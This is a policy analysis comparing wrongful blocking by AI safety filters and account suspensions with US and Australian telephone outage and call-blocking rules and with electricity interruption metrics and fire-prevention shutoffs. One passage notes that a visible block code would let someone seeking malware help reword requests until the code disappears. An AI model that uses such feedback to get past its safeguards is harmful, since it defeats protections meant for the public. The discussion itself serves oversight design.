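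Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported in July that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention "was also blocked". Blocking a public health agency could matter far more than blocking a student. But the claim appears to rest on this report alone, which is too little evidence to judge what the agency lost.

Anthropic's decision to reveal its hidden limits on frontier AI development let users see when they were being blocked, but it could also mean more mistaken blocks for a time. A spokesperson warned Fortune (2026) that "users may experience more false positives as we refine these classifiers".

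### Suspended accounts

Delangue also worried that if the company used commercial models during an attack, the provider might flag its account. A flagged account could lose access to every model at once, including for work unrelated to security.

The best evidence of wrongful suspensions comes from the providers' own records, namely OpenAI's log of the accounts it wrongly suspended or limited in June 2026 and Anthropic's tally of bans reversed on appeal. Anthropic's tally shows that many suspended users got their accounts back, but not how long they waited or what they lost in the meantime.

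The unconfirmed complaint from a business that lost access to its billing page is much weaker evidence. It does suggest that a company may be unable to manage its subscription while it waits for an appeal, a harm that OpenAI's log doesn't include.

### How the cases compare

The cases differ in how well the facts are established and in how easily the users could find a replacement.

| Case | Who attests it | Length of the loss | Substitute | Harm |
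|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's log analysis | The company, in two published accounts | No figure in its disclosure | GLM-5.2 on its own machines | Extra work in an emergency; worse damage possible but not shown |
| Ng's security review | Ng, first-hand | Not reported | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | None reported |
| Famulare's coding sessions | Famulare, in a public bug report | Nearly every session; end date unknown | Opus 4.8 | Weaker model; nothing further reported |
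| Biology users of Fable 5 | Anthropic | About 40 days under the broad filter | Opus 4.8 | Weaker answers; effect on research unknown |
| Suspended OpenAI accounts | OpenAI's incident log | More than five hours for some | Other companies' models | None reported |
| Limited Codex accounts | OpenAI's incident log | About three days | Other companies' models | None reported |

Providers confirm the losses that affected many customers at once. When only one team was blocked, the evidence comes from that team, which often has a reason to favour open models. These accounts may still be true. Hugging Face's is detailed, and Anthropic's description of its filters suggests that this kind of mistake is quite likely. But without the provider's records, an outsider cannot check how many requests the filter blocked or how long each delay lasted.

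In several of these cases, the losses were small because the blocked users had substitutes. Ng could switch models, and Hugging Face had the staff and machines to run its own. A hospital whose software is built on one provider's model could do neither during an appointment, and a small business that loses its account might also lose access to the documents and automated processes it keeps there.

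None of these cases involves a reported death or injury. The documented harm is lost time, weaker answers and extra work, while the more serious harm at Hugging Face remains a possibility. The lack of reported injuries is only weak evidence that wrongful blocks have never injured anybody, because most published complaints come from programmers and security specialists. In the hospital example, where a filter withholds a warning about two drugs, neither the doctor nor the patient would know that a warning had been withheld.

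## How telephone companies must report outages and correct wrongly blocked calls

For more than twenty years, US telephone companies have had to report large outages to a regulator. Separate rules cover legitimate calls that they block by mistake. The blocking rules are the closest parallel to rules for AI filters, because telephone companies also use software to guess which traffic is harmful and sometimes guess wrong.

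### What counts as a reportable outage

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, created its Network Outage Reporting System in 2004 to get quick and accurate information about disruptions that could affect security, public health or the economy. The attacks of September 11, 2001 had damaged telephone lines and disrupted mobile service in Lower Manhattan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* (2025).

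The current rules, in eCFR's *Disruptions to Communications*, define an outage as a significant loss of a user's ability to connect, caused by "failure or degradation in the performance of a communications provider's network". If a spam filter blocks a clinic's calls while everything else runs normally, the clinic has lost service but the network has arguably not failed. The telephone company therefore probably does not have to report the loss, however many calls the filter stops.

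Under the general test, a telephone company must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes (the number of users multiplied by the length of the interruption in minutes). The FCC's 2004 order gives the simplest example, a 30-minute outage that could affect 30,000 users. The other rows in the table below are invented examples.

| Users who could be affected | Length | User-minutes | Reportable under the general test? |
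|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30 minutes | 900,000 | Yes, just |
| 29,000 | 30 minutes | 870,000 | No |
| 2,500 | 6 hours | 900,000 | Yes, just |
| 1,000,000 | 29 minutes | 29,000,000 | No, too short |
| 100 | 6 days | 864,000 | No |

The test works well for large failures but poorly for outages that affect small groups. A village with 100 lines could lose telephone service for six days without anyone having to report it to the FCC.

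The word "potentially" makes the count easier because companies don't have to find out who was actually inconvenienced. A landline company counts the working telephone numbers that the fault could have cut off, whether or not anybody tried to call. A mobile company multiplies the number of disabled cell sites by its average number of users per site.

For some of the equipment that connects networks to each other, companies count failed calls instead. They must report an outage if it lasts at least 30 minutes and prevents at least 90,000 calls from getting through. A company without live figures may estimate from past traffic at the same time on the same day of the week, but the threshold then falls to 30,000 calls. A company that cannot produce any usable figure must report the outage anyway.

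A 30-minute outage is reportable, regardless of how many customers it affects, if it could affect certain priority facilities, which may include major military bases, nuclear power plants and large airports. For airports, a fault can also qualify if it attracts media attention and the company's reporting staff know about the coverage.

### Deadlines, confidentiality and what the FCC does with reports

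The deadlines run from when the company discovers the outage. They are looser for companies that carry calls over the internet (voice over internet protocol, or VoIP).

| Filing | Landline, cable and mobile companies | VoIP companies |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | 120 minutes | 24 hours, or 240 minutes if emergency call centres could be affected |
| Initial report | 72 hours | None |
| Final report | 30 days | 30 days |

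The notification is short and covers who is reporting, when the trouble began, what went wrong, which area and services it affects, and whom to contact. The final report must contain all relevant information, and the person who files it swears that it is accurate. A company may withdraw a notification that it filed by mistake, which makes it less risky to report early. For VoIP, the user-minute test applies only to a complete loss of service, so a company need not report a badly degraded connection under that test.

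The FCC presumes that these reports are confidential. Since 2021 it has shared them with federal and state agencies that show a need to know, but those agencies may publish only anonymous totals that combine data from at least four companies. State utility commissions supported wider access, saying it would help them respond to outages, while some industry groups argued that certain data would confuse state officials. Customers still cannot use the reports to find out which company fails most often. AI companies' status pages are public, though less complete.

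According to the Congressional Research Service, FCC staff use the reports to assess major outages, look for trends and promote better practices. Customers who lost service don't benefit directly from a report, but it may make later outages shorter or rarer.

The FCC can also investigate outages publicly. Its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026) asked consumers, public safety bodies and government agencies to describe the effects of a Verizon outage on 14 January 2026 that lasted at least ten hours and affected millions of customers. Two million users without service for ten hours would amount to 1.2 billion user-minutes, more than 1,300 times the reporting threshold. The FCC still had reason to ask about the effects, because user-minutes don't measure whether somebody missed a delivery or failed to reach an ambulance.

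### Recent changes to the rules

The thresholds and deadlines above were still in force in August 2026. The main recent changes concern a separate system for disasters, in which companies report daily on the state of their equipment. Ordinary outage reports are suspended for companies that file these daily reports, and the FCC (2025) clarified the scope of that suspension.

The FCC's *Resilient Networks* (2026), an order adopted in May, replaced up to ten disaster worksheets with one form and dropped questions that had been of little use to emergency managers. It also stopped requiring a final disaster report and exempted companies that do not run their own networks. Those two changes took effect on 30 June, according to tlp.law's *FCC Publishes Report and Order to Modernize DIRS in Federal Register* (2026), while other changes were delayed indefinitely.

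One delayed change would require AT&T to report separately on FirstNet, the network it runs for emergency services. AT&T objected that its customers could already check the network's status on an online portal. The FCC rejected this argument because agencies that were not customers could not see the portal, and AT&T did not have to post information within any set time. AI companies could make the same argument about their status pages. Those pages are usually public, so only the FCC's second objection fully applies to them. That objection is still serious, because a company that writes its own status page decides what to include and when.

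The FCC also refused industry's request to extend the suspension of ordinary outage reports to smaller disasters. It agreed with the consumer group Public Knowledge that it would lose information about causes and affected customers, since the disaster system mainly covers the state of equipment.

These duties have never covered every communications service. When Verizon's internet customers in the north-eastern United States lost service in 2021, the FCC's *Incident Report* (2021) noted that no rule required companies to report internet outages, so the FCC had to investigate the outage itself. The user-minute thresholds still apply to telephone and paging services. An online AI service resembles internet access more than it resembles a telephone line, which weakens any argument that AI outages must be reportable because telephone outages are.

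### Emergency calls

US companies must warn an emergency call centre much sooner than they must tell the FCC. Within 30 minutes of discovering an outage that could affect a 911 centre, they must notify the centre by telephone and in writing, unless they have agreed with it on another method. The notice must include the cause, the area affected and the expected repair time, as far as the company knows them. The company must send a first update within two hours. Companies must also check each year that they have the right contact details. The same duties apply to outages that could affect 988, the national suicide and crisis line.

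Most of the triggers for reporting a 911 outage still use a threshold of 900,000 user-minutes. The one exception is that if a switch that routes emergency calls cannot process them for 30 minutes, the outage is reportable regardless of how few people could have called.

Australia's rules are stricter about the outcome, requiring telephone companies to ensure that emergency calls get through "at all times". The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), described the duty this way after Optus, the country's second-largest telephone company, failed to meet it in September 2025.

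The failure began at 12.30 a.m. on 18 September with a routine firewall upgrade in South Australia. An independent review by Kerry Schott found that Optus gave its contractor, Nokia, incorrect instructions and that Nokia chose the wrong method (RNZ, 2025). The engineers shut down key equipment without first redirecting the calls that passed through it. Ordinary calls connected by another route, but many calls to 000, Australia's emergency number, failed.

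The Optus fault lasted almost 14 hours. About 75% of the more than 600 emergency calls made through that part of the network failed, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, but RNZ later gave the number as two. These reported links do not prove that the callers would have survived if they had got through.

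Optus's monitoring showed nothing unusual after the firewall upgrade. iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reported that its chief executive, Stephen Rue, acknowledged the company did not specifically monitor whether emergency calls were getting through. The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure* reported that Optus and Nokia took about 13 hours to realise what had happened, and that Optus did not know how many callers were affected until midnight. A reporting deadline that starts on discovery would not have begun during those 13 hours.

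Optus's overall traffic looked normal because the calls that failed were a tiny share of it, so the company needed a separate check on that kind of call. In the same way, an AI status page can show no fault while a filter blocks almost every question on one subject.

The case also shows why it matters that the US rules count everyone who could have called. If Optus had counted only the about 600 people who tried to reach emergency services, and assumed that each lost service for the full 14 hours, the total would have been about 504,000 user-minutes, well below the general US threshold.

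Mobile phones are supposed to switch to another company's network for an emergency call when their own cannot carry it. This backup also failed, and the review could not determine why. TelSoc quotes the review's conclusion that the problem was "most troubling and possibly one for the entire industry". Optus began testing Apple and Samsung handsets with a university in Sydney.

Schott's review found at least ten mistakes. For example, some engineers missed meetings held to assess the work, and the plan did not clearly include rerouting traffic before isolating the firewall. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on a blog about system failures, criticised the review for departing from the software industry's ideal of blameless investigations. Optus's chairman announced financial penalties and possible dismissals on the day the review came out.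 Staff who expect to lose their jobs have a reason not to report future mistakes, even if such penalties may satisfy the public.

Australia had already reviewed its emergency-call rules after an earlier Optus outage in November 2023. According to the Department of Infrastructure, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including a new Triple Zero Custodian to oversee the emergency-call service. After the 2025 failure, the Custodian asked ACMA for the first time to use its power to direct a company. According to ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026), the regulator ordered Optus to hand over its procedures for responding to outages and testing network changes. ACMA also registered a revised industry code on emergency calls and another on testing networks and phones.

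On 30 July 2026, ACMA (2026) took Optus to court. It alleges that the company breached two duties on 1,005 occasions by failing to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million if the court counts each occasion once. Optus companies paid just over A$12 million in penalties for the 2023 outage.

Six weeks later, on 11 September 2026, another Optus fault affected customers in three states for 76 minutes, as CNA's *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Singtel-owned Optus outage* (2026) reported. Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026) reported that 46 emergency calls failed. Strict duties and the threat of a large fine had not prevented another failure. This one ended much sooner, perhaps because Optus had improved its monitoring,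 or just because the fault was easier to find.

### The rules for wrongly blocked calls

The FCC's blocking rules are meant to stop robocalls, automated calls that often come from fraudsters. A telephone company checks the caller's displayed number, whether the network can confirm that number, and the pattern of recent calls. If its software classifies the call as unwanted, the company can block it before the phone rings. A pharmacy that phones hundreds of patients in an hour may have a calling pattern much like a fraudster's.

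Companies worried about blocking lawful calls have some protection. Under eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, the company that serves the person being called may block unwanted calls without liability under the Communications Act or FCC rules. It must meet several conditions:

- It uses reasonable analysis, which takes account of confirmed caller identity where available.
- Customers can opt out of the blocking and have enough information to decide.
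- It treats callers and competitors alike.
- It adds no separate charge for blocking to the customer's bill.
- It gives blocked callers a free way to complain.

A company can also block calls without letting customers opt out, but only when a pattern of calls is "highly likely to be illegal". People must oversee this blocking, and the company must stop as soon as it knows the calls are probably lawful. It must also tell customers that it blocks calls this way.

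This protection covers a company that makes an honest mistake with reasonable software, although the rule does not mention claims under contracts or state law. A similar protection covers companies that block some lawful calls while obeying an FCC order to stop a particular stream of illegal ones.

In return, the company owes something to both the caller and the person called.

| Duty | Who benefits | Time limit |
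|---|---|---|
| Send back a code showing that the call was blocked | Caller | Immediately |
| Provide a public contact point for complaints, free of charge | Caller | Status update within 24 hours in at least some disputes |
| Stop the blocking once a mistake is confirmed | Both | "Promptly" |
| List the calls blocked in the past 28 days, on request | Person called | Three business days |

The list covers only blocking that customers can accept or refuse. When a telephone company blocks suspected illegal calls across its whole network, its customers have no right under this rule to see which of those calls it stopped.

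The rules that let companies block calls do not cover calls to 911. Companies must also make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency centres and government emergency numbers, since a dispatcher may need to ring back a caller who was cut off. The ban on blocking calls to 911 is nearly absolute because the software can recognise the number. Identifying every number an emergency centre might call from is harder, which probably explains the weaker duty.

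### Whether the redress works

There seem to be no public figures on how many callers complain about wrongful blocking, how many complaints succeed or how long callers wait. The blocking rules do not require companies to report their mistakes to the FCC, and the outage rules probably do not cover these mistakes. Outsiders can therefore learn more about wrongful bans from Anthropic's published count of account appeals and reversals than they can learn about wrongly blocked calls through these rules.

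At first, the FCC (2017) only encouraged companies to set up a simple way of fixing blocking errors. The FCC (2020) then required a single contact point when it introduced the protection from liability. A year later, the FCC (2021) extended that protection to some network-wide blocking and required companies to be more open about blocked calls. These changes suggest that voluntary correction did not work well enough, but Congress had asked for some of them in a 2019 law against robocalls, so not all of them necessarily reflect a failure of the earlier rules.

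Callers still had trouble telling a blocked call from one that nobody answered. The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) requires internet-based networks, from 25 March 2026, to use a single code, 603+, for calls they block after analysing them. A hospital with a modern telephone system could now count these codes and notice that a telephone company had started blocking its appointment reminders. Someone calling from an ordinary phone may benefit much less, and the rule is too new to judge by its results.

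The complaints process, as written, has several weaknesses. The company that blocked the call decides whether the claim is credible, and the rule provides no outside appeal. Each company has its own contact point, so a clinic blocked by several companies has to complain to each one. The rule sets no time limit for "promptly". People who send text messages can use a company's contact point only if they can document that the company blocked their messages.

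Even the 24-hour deadline has an unclear scope. The FCC's 2025 order describes it as a deadline for updates on blocking disputes in general, but the rule's wording applies it to disputes about caller identity. The rule's only deadline for resolving a complaint is "a reasonable time", so a caller could get an update the next day and still be blocked a month later.

### What carries over to AI services

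The four test events show where the telephone rules would help if they applied to AI.

| Event | Treatment under the telephone rules |
|---|---|
| 1. Six-hour chatbot outage | Report to the regulator if at least 2,500 users could be affected |
| 2. Filter blocks a security team's logs | Probably no report; an immediate code and a right to complain |
| 3. Firm loses its account for five days | Probably neither, because the company suspended a customer rather than blocking a call |
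| 4. Filter withholds a hospital's drug warning | Same as event 2, unless the message counted as an emergency call |

The patient's injury in event 4 makes no difference under these rules, which are based on counts of users, minutes and blocked calls, not on whether anybody was hurt. Companies can therefore apply them easily within two hours of a failure, when nobody yet knows who has been harmed, but a serious injury to one person may never appear in the outage system.

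AI providers could easily copy the response code. If Anthropic returned a separate code for filtered requests instead of the success code it returns now, a hospital or security team could measure its own losses with ordinary monitoring tools. A list of recently blocked requests would also help administrators find refusals that their staff did not notice or report.

Both would also help attackers. A fraudster who learns that a number is blocked can switch to another, and someone seeking help with malware can reword a request until the code no longer appears. AI providers already show most refusals openly, so a code would reveal much more only where a provider secretly weakens its answers.

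The case for redress is stronger for telephones than for AI in one respect, because a call may pass through several companies' networks and the caller often has no contract with the company that blocks it. Without a public rule, that company has little reason to answer a complaint. Most AI users can complain to a company they have an account with, but those who use AI through somebody else's product, such as the doctor in event 4, may not know which provider's filter was responsible.

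Callers also have no substitute for the recipient's telephone company, because only that company can connect a call to the recipient's number. Hugging Face and Andrew Ng, by contrast, both finished their work with other AI models. A business that has built its software around one model and cannot change it quickly is in a position closer to the caller's.

Regulators have more control over telephone companies than over AI providers because telephone companies depend on numbers and radio frequencies that public bodies allocate. The FCC also has decades of experience with these companies. AI providers do not need comparable permission to offer a chatbot. A reporting duty for them would need its own legal basis and a regulator able to check the reports.

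The largest difference is that an AI model writes the answer it delivers, while a telephone company only carries other people's conversations. Call-blocking software mostly looks at numbers and calling patterns, and a caller can prove that a number belongs to a pharmacy. Mistakenly unblocking a number usually leads to some unwanted calls, but a mistaken exception to an AI model's safeguards could give someone working instructions for an attack. Proof of identity also helps less with AI, because an employee of a real laboratory can still ask for something dangerous.

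For the same reason, the ban on blocking 911 calls has no simple equivalent for AI models. Telephone software can recognise an emergency call by its three digits, but anyone can tell an AI model that a request is urgent. A provider could register hospitals and incident-response teams before an emergency, similar to how the FCC's rules identify priority facilities in advance. Those users could get a faster human review when a filter blocks them, but they would not have an automatic right to every answer.

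## How electricity suppliers measure, compensate and justify interruptions

Telephone companies report outages to the FCC one at a time. Electricity companies also calculate how much service their average customer loses in a year, and in some countries they pay customers after a long power cut. In California they sometimes cut the power on purpose to avoid starting a wildfire, and must then justify the decision to a regulator. AI providers make a similar choice when they block a whole subject to prevent misuse.

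### Three measures of lost service

Engineers describe the reliability of an electricity network with three indices, which the engineering association IEEE defines in a standard. The State of Michigan publishes plain versions of the formulas:

- SAIDI (System Average Interruption Duration Index) is the average number of minutes lost per customer in a year. It equals all customers' lost minutes divided by the number of customers served.
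- SAIFI (System Average Interruption Frequency Index) is the average number of interruptions per customer. It equals the number of customer interruptions divided by the number of customers served.
- CAIDI (Customer Average Interruption Duration Index) is the average length of an interruption. It equals lost minutes divided by customer interruptions, or SAIDI divided by SAIFI.

Suppose a company serves 100,000 customers. In one year, 5,000 of them lose power for 120 minutes and another 1,000 lose it for 600 minutes. Each group loses 600,000 minutes, so the total is 1.2 million user-minutes, to use the term from the telephone rules.

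SAIDI = 1,200,000 ÷ 100,000 = 12 minutes

SAIFI = 6,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.06

CAIDI = 1,200,000 ÷ 6,000 = 200 minutes

No customer in this example lost power for the average of 12 minutes. Ninety-four per cent had no interruption, while 1% lost power for ten hours. Concentric Energy Advisors' *Customer-Focused Reliability Metrics* (2026), a consultancy report, warns that improving averages can hide places where the power keeps failing. It recommends two further IEEE measures: the share of customers who had more than a chosen number of interruptions, and the share whose interruptions lasted longer than a chosen time. An AI provider could similarly calculate the share of users its filter blocked more than five times in a month, which would reveal a group like the security analysts who experience all of a service's wrongful blocks.

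The indices exclude very short interruptions. California's Public Utilities Commission, or CPUC (2026), counts an interruption in SAIFI only if it lasts more than five minutes. Electricity Canada's *System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI)* gives the Canadian limit as one minute. A filter blocks a request in seconds, so an AI version of these indices would have to measure the time from the first block until the user gets a usable answer.

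### Why storms drop out of the figures

Companies often publish a second set of indices that leaves out "major event days", mostly days with severe storms. Electricity Canada says the industry regards these events as outside the company's control. Without the exclusion, one hurricane could hide the effect of several years of better or worse routine maintenance.

IEEE (2004) sets out the standard method, which uses five years of daily SAIDI values. The company calculates the mean (α) and standard deviation (β) of the natural logarithms of these values. The threshold for a major event day is e^(α + 2.5β). With invented values of −1.6 for α and 1.2 for β, the threshold is about 4.1 minutes. If both power cuts in the example above came from one storm, that day's SAIDI would be 12 minutes. The company would exclude the day, and if it had no other interruptions, its adjusted SAIDI for the year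 would be zero.

The New England figures in the US Energy Information Administration's table *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State* show how much the exclusion can remove.

| New England | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| SAIDI, all events | 480.5 minutes | 419.6 minutes |
| SAIDI without major events | 107.8 minutes | 112.3 minutes |
| SAIFI, all events | 1.398 | 1.382 |
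| SAIFI without major events | 0.944 | 0.951 |

Major events caused about three-quarters of the lost minutes in both years. Customers lost less time in 2024 than in the year before, but the adjusted figure got slightly worse. Subtracting one 2024 row from the other suggests that the average interruption during a major event lasted about 12 hours. Companies can't prevent storms, but they decide how many repair crews to keep and how often to trim trees. The adjusted figure leaves out the effects of those decisions on the worst days.

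The method also assigns an interruption that lasts several days to the day it began. If Anthropic used it, all 19 days of the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 27,000 minutes per customer, would be recorded under 12 June. Excluding that day would remove the entire withdrawal from the year's figures.

### Automatic payments in Great Britain

Great Britain's local network companies, which own the wires that lead to homes and businesses, must pay customers when they miss guaranteed standards set by the energy regulator Ofgem. UK Power Networks' *Compensation* says that a power cut of less than 12 hours would not normally qualify for a payment, so one lasting six hours, like the chatbot outage in event 1, would normally go uncompensated.

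The regulations set the payments in advance and cap some of them, so customers do not have to show how much they lost in a power cut. Ofgem raises the amounts every April in line with consumer prices, most recently on 1 April 2026 (Ofgem, 2026).

The duty still applies after severe weather, but with separate time limits for restoring power, as Ofgem's *Statutory consultation on amendments to the Electricity (Standards of Performance) Regulations 2015* (2023) explains. Ofgem reviewed those rules after Storm Arwen in November 2021 did the worst damage to the electricity system in over 15 years. The British scheme therefore keeps some pressure on companies during events that the adjusted American indices leave out.

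Most payments are automatic. National Grid's *The Guaranteed Standards of Performance Customer Payment Scheme* (2026) asks customers to claim only when the company may not know that it missed a standard. *Standard Issue Update*, from the British consumer charity Citizens Advice, found that introducing automatic payment sharply increased the number of customers paid for planned power cuts made without warning. Many people had evidently not been claiming money they were owed.

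Electricity and gas networks paid customers nearly £84 million in compensation between 2018/19 and 2021/22, and left more than £4.5 million unpaid, about 5% of what they owed. Electricity companies lost £2.42 million in revenue as a penalty for failing to pay.

To compensate customers automatically, a company must know who lost service and for how long. An electricity network company can usually tell which homes a broken line supplies. An AI provider knows which requests its filter blocked, but not which of them were legitimate, so it could pay automatically only for mistakes it had already confirmed. Whether blocked AI users have any right to compensation is a separate legal question.

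### Disconnecting a single customer

A supplier may also cut off one household, usually over an unpaid bill. The disconnection is wrongful if the customer had paid or if the law protected that household. It resembles the suspended account in event 3 more closely than a storm outage does, because the supplier has made a judgment about one customer.

The main protection is advance warning. In California, utilities must tell some customers in person before disconnecting them, according to CPUC's *Staff’s Unofficial Compendium of Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Guidelines and Rules* (2022). A visit lets the customer show proof of payment, or show that they depend on equipment such as a ventilator, while the power is still on. Many US states also let a doctor's certificate delay disconnection for someone who is seriously ill or depends on medical equipment.

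Anthropic's appeal form, by contrast, is for users who have already lost their accounts. A provider that suspects an attack has good reason to suspend without warning, because a warned attacker could use the remaining time to finish it. Giving a customer two days' notice over an unpaid bill carries no such risk. The argument for immediate suspension is much weaker when the suspected breach is minor, such as signing up from an unsupported country.

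### Cutting the power to prevent a fire

A Californian utility may switch off a power line before strong wind arrives, because the wind could blow a branch onto the line and start a fire in dry grass. The state calls this a Public Safety Power Shutoff. It is a protective cut-off, like the June withdrawal of Fable 5, and it deliberately takes power from customers who have done nothing wrong.

In California, the utility decides when to cut power for public safety. The California Public Utilities Commission's (CPUC) *Public Safety Power Shutoffs (PSPS)* dates this authority to 2012, when the commission ruled that state law already allowed utilities to make such shutoffs. The CPUC has refused to set fixed triggers for them. It rejected a proposal to stop San Diego Gas & Electric from cutting power at wind speeds below 91 miles per hour, because dry vegetation could make a shutoff necessary in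 weaker winds.

The CPUC can review a shutoff afterwards. The utility has to show that the shutoff was necessary, that other available measures would not have been enough, that it reasonably believed the danger was imminent and significant, and that it tried to reduce the harm to customers. For San Diego Gas & Electric, the CPUC can use these factors to decide whether the shutoff qualifies for an exemption from liability. This exemption is somewhat like the protection for telephone companies that block calls reasonably. In practice, the utilities have had wide discretion. The CPUC acknowledged in June 2021 that it had never reviewed whether a decision to call a shutoff was reasonable.

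Utilities must give notice in stages whenever possible:

| Timing | Who must hear |
|---|---|
| 48–72 hours before | Emergency services, water and communications companies, and other public safety partners |
| 24–48 hours before | All other affected customers |
| 1–4 hours before, if possible | All affected customers |
| When the power goes off, just before it returns, and once it is back | All affected customers |
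| Within two hours of a decision to cancel | Everyone affected by the planned shutoff |

A text message may not be enough for customers who depend on powered medical equipment, so the rules call for notification plans that go as far as a visit. Utilities find many of these customers through Medical Baseline, a discount programme for people who need electricity for medical reasons. Utilities must also keep a list of hospitals, fire stations and other critical facilities.

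### The report after each shutoff

The utility must report to the CPUC within ten days of a shutoff, and the CPUC publishes the reports in an online archive, *PSPS Post-Event Reports*. The FCC keeps the telephone outage reports it receives confidential.

CPUC's *Template for Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Post-Event and Lessons Learned Report* (2026) requires a utility to report the number of customers affected and the hours lost, along with its threshold, the forecast and the actual weather for each line. The utility must also count and explain every missed warning, and explain why any line took more than 24 hours to restore. It must report all complaints, which the template defines as "any expression of grief, pain, or dissatisfaction".

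The utility must then justify the cut by quantifying the harm to customers, residents and the public, explaining how it weighed that harm against the benefit, and describing the alternatives it considered. A vice-president or more senior officer signs the report under penalty of perjury. The utility supplies the risk model used to estimate both the harm and the benefit, so a company that overestimates the danger of fire could easily pass this seemingly demanding test.

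Line inspections provide one check on the model. Crews look for damage before they restore power, and the report must list anything that might have started a fire had the line been live. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, describes a shutoff on 15 July 2026 in its *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026). The shutoff affected 5,186 customers, including 151 on Medical Baseline, along with 129 critical facilities. Crews found no damage or hazards.

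A shutoff may have been justified even if crews find nothing afterwards. If a one-in-twenty chance of starting a catastrophic fire justifies cutting the power, crews should expect to find nothing after most justified shutoffs. Only a long run of reports could show whether the threshold is too low. For an AI filter, the equivalent would be a review of blocked requests.

The July report also lists PG&E's failures. The weather changed too quickly for the company to warn its public safety partners 48 hours ahead, and 16 customers got no warning. PG&E restored power in an average of 3.6 hours after the wind eased.

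PG&E publishes many of its thresholds for shutting off power. It considers a shutoff only if several minimum conditions are met, such as sustained wind above 19 miles per hour and relative humidity below 30%. One of its further tests multiplies the chance that weather will cause a fire on the line by the chance that the fire will be catastrophic. PG&E may cut power even when a line seems unlikely to fail, if a fire there would spread fast enough. Anthropic defended its broad biology filter in much the same way.

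### The 2019 shutoffs and later use

In 2019 PG&E carried out seven shutoffs that affected more than two million customers, by Courthouse News' count. Some people probably appear in that total more than once, because they lost power in several shutoffs.

The company handled the shutoffs badly. The CPUC found that its website was not working for most of one shutoff and that its outage maps were inaccurate. Across three shutoffs, the company gave no advance notice to about 50,000 customers, or to another 1,100 customers on Medical Baseline.

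In May 2021 a judge at the CPUC set a penalty of $106 million, which PG&E could still appeal. The judge subtracted $86 million that the company had already credited to customers' bills at the governor's demand, with $100 going to each household and $250 to each small business. Of the remaining $20 million, $12.2 million was for customers in the affected areas generally, $6.4 million for those on Medical Baseline, and $1.4 million for a programme that supplies backup batteries to disabled people. PG&E conceded that it "fell short of what our customers expect and deserve", CBS News reported.

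The penalty was for how PG&E carried out the shutoffs and did not depend on whether the fire danger had justified them. In a second decision the next month, the CPUC (2021) came closer to that question, finding that PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric had not properly considered the risks their 2019 shutoffs created for the public. It barred them from collecting revenue for the electricity they did not sell during future shutoffs until they showed they had improved at weighing and reporting the harm.

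PG&E's shutoffs then became much smaller. They affected 653,000 customers in 2020 and 80,400 in 2021, although the number of shutoffs fell only from seven to five. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *California Utilities Shut Off Power for Fewer People* confirms the trend using the CPUC's public data. The penalties may have contributed, but so may milder weather, and the decline began before either 2021 decision. PG&E still makes large cuts when the wind is bad. A shutoff in October 2026 left nearly 70,000 of its customers without power, according to CBS News' *Nearly 70,000 PG&E customers lose power across California amid fire concerns* (2026).

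Southern California Edison's shutoffs, by contrast, affected more customers each year, rising from 34,000 in 2023 to about 137,000 in 2024 and nearly 526,000 in the first seven months of 2025, according to LAist's *California’s blackout dilemma* (2025). An Edison vice-president explained that the company had added 130,000 customers to its high-risk area and that two wet years had left more vegetation to burn. But two shutoffs during the January 2025 windstorms account for 515,589 customers, about 98% of the 2025 figure. Extreme wind therefore probably explains most of the increase, though the larger risk area may have made those two shutoffs bigger.

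Edison also tightened its criteria during 2025. Southern California Edison (2025) estimated that, in weather like that of 2024, the change would mean 20–40% more days on alert and shutoffs up to twice as large. A small change in a threshold can cut off power to many more people, just as a small change in an AI filter's threshold can block many more users.

In October, the president of the regulator, CPUC, wrote to Edison's chief executive to complain about the size and length of the shutoffs, one of which lasted 15 days, and about missing warnings (*SCE’s Public Safety Power Shutoff Program*, 2025). She also noted that effective reporting depends on how a utility decides where one shutoff ends and the next begins. An AI provider would have even more freedom in deciding this, since it could count a week of wrongful blocks as one event or as 70,000.

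Southern California Edison's *2026 Public Safety Power Shutoff Action Plan* (2026) describes how the company intends to interrupt fewer customers. The company plans to insulate or bury more lines, which lets it raise the wind speed at which it shuts off their power. It is also dividing lines into smaller sections. A new switch and weather station on one line reduced the number of customers likely to lose power from 1,645 to 65. Anthropic did something similar when it narrowed its biology filter in August 2026. Both companies could then interrupt fewer people without simply accepting more danger.

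### Automatic cuts, reported every month

A planned shutoff resembles a decision to block a whole subject. An AI filter that judges one request at a time is more like PG&E's fast-trip settings, which switch off a line within a fraction of a second when equipment detects a fault. Nobody reviews the shutoff first, and customers get no warning.

Since November 2021, PG&E has had to send the CPUC a monthly report on every fast-trip cut. According to PG&E's *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026), the data must include the length of each cut, its cause if known, and how often the same line has tripped. The company also counts the affected schools, hospitals, Medical Baseline customers and people who need electricity to stay alive. A second state agency asked PG&E to report any changes to the settings, estimate the fires the settings had prevented, and explain how it made the estimate.

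Even electricity suppliers find some of the harm hard to count. A home with an electric well pump loses its water along with its power, but PG&E does not know which customers have wells. It counts only those who proved they had one when they applied for a generator rebate. Similarly, an AI provider can identify doctors and security teams only if they have registered.

The monthly format suits frequent, automatic errors better than a long report on each one. It would also show when the same users were blocked repeatedly, which a yearly average would miss.

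### How far the comparison goes

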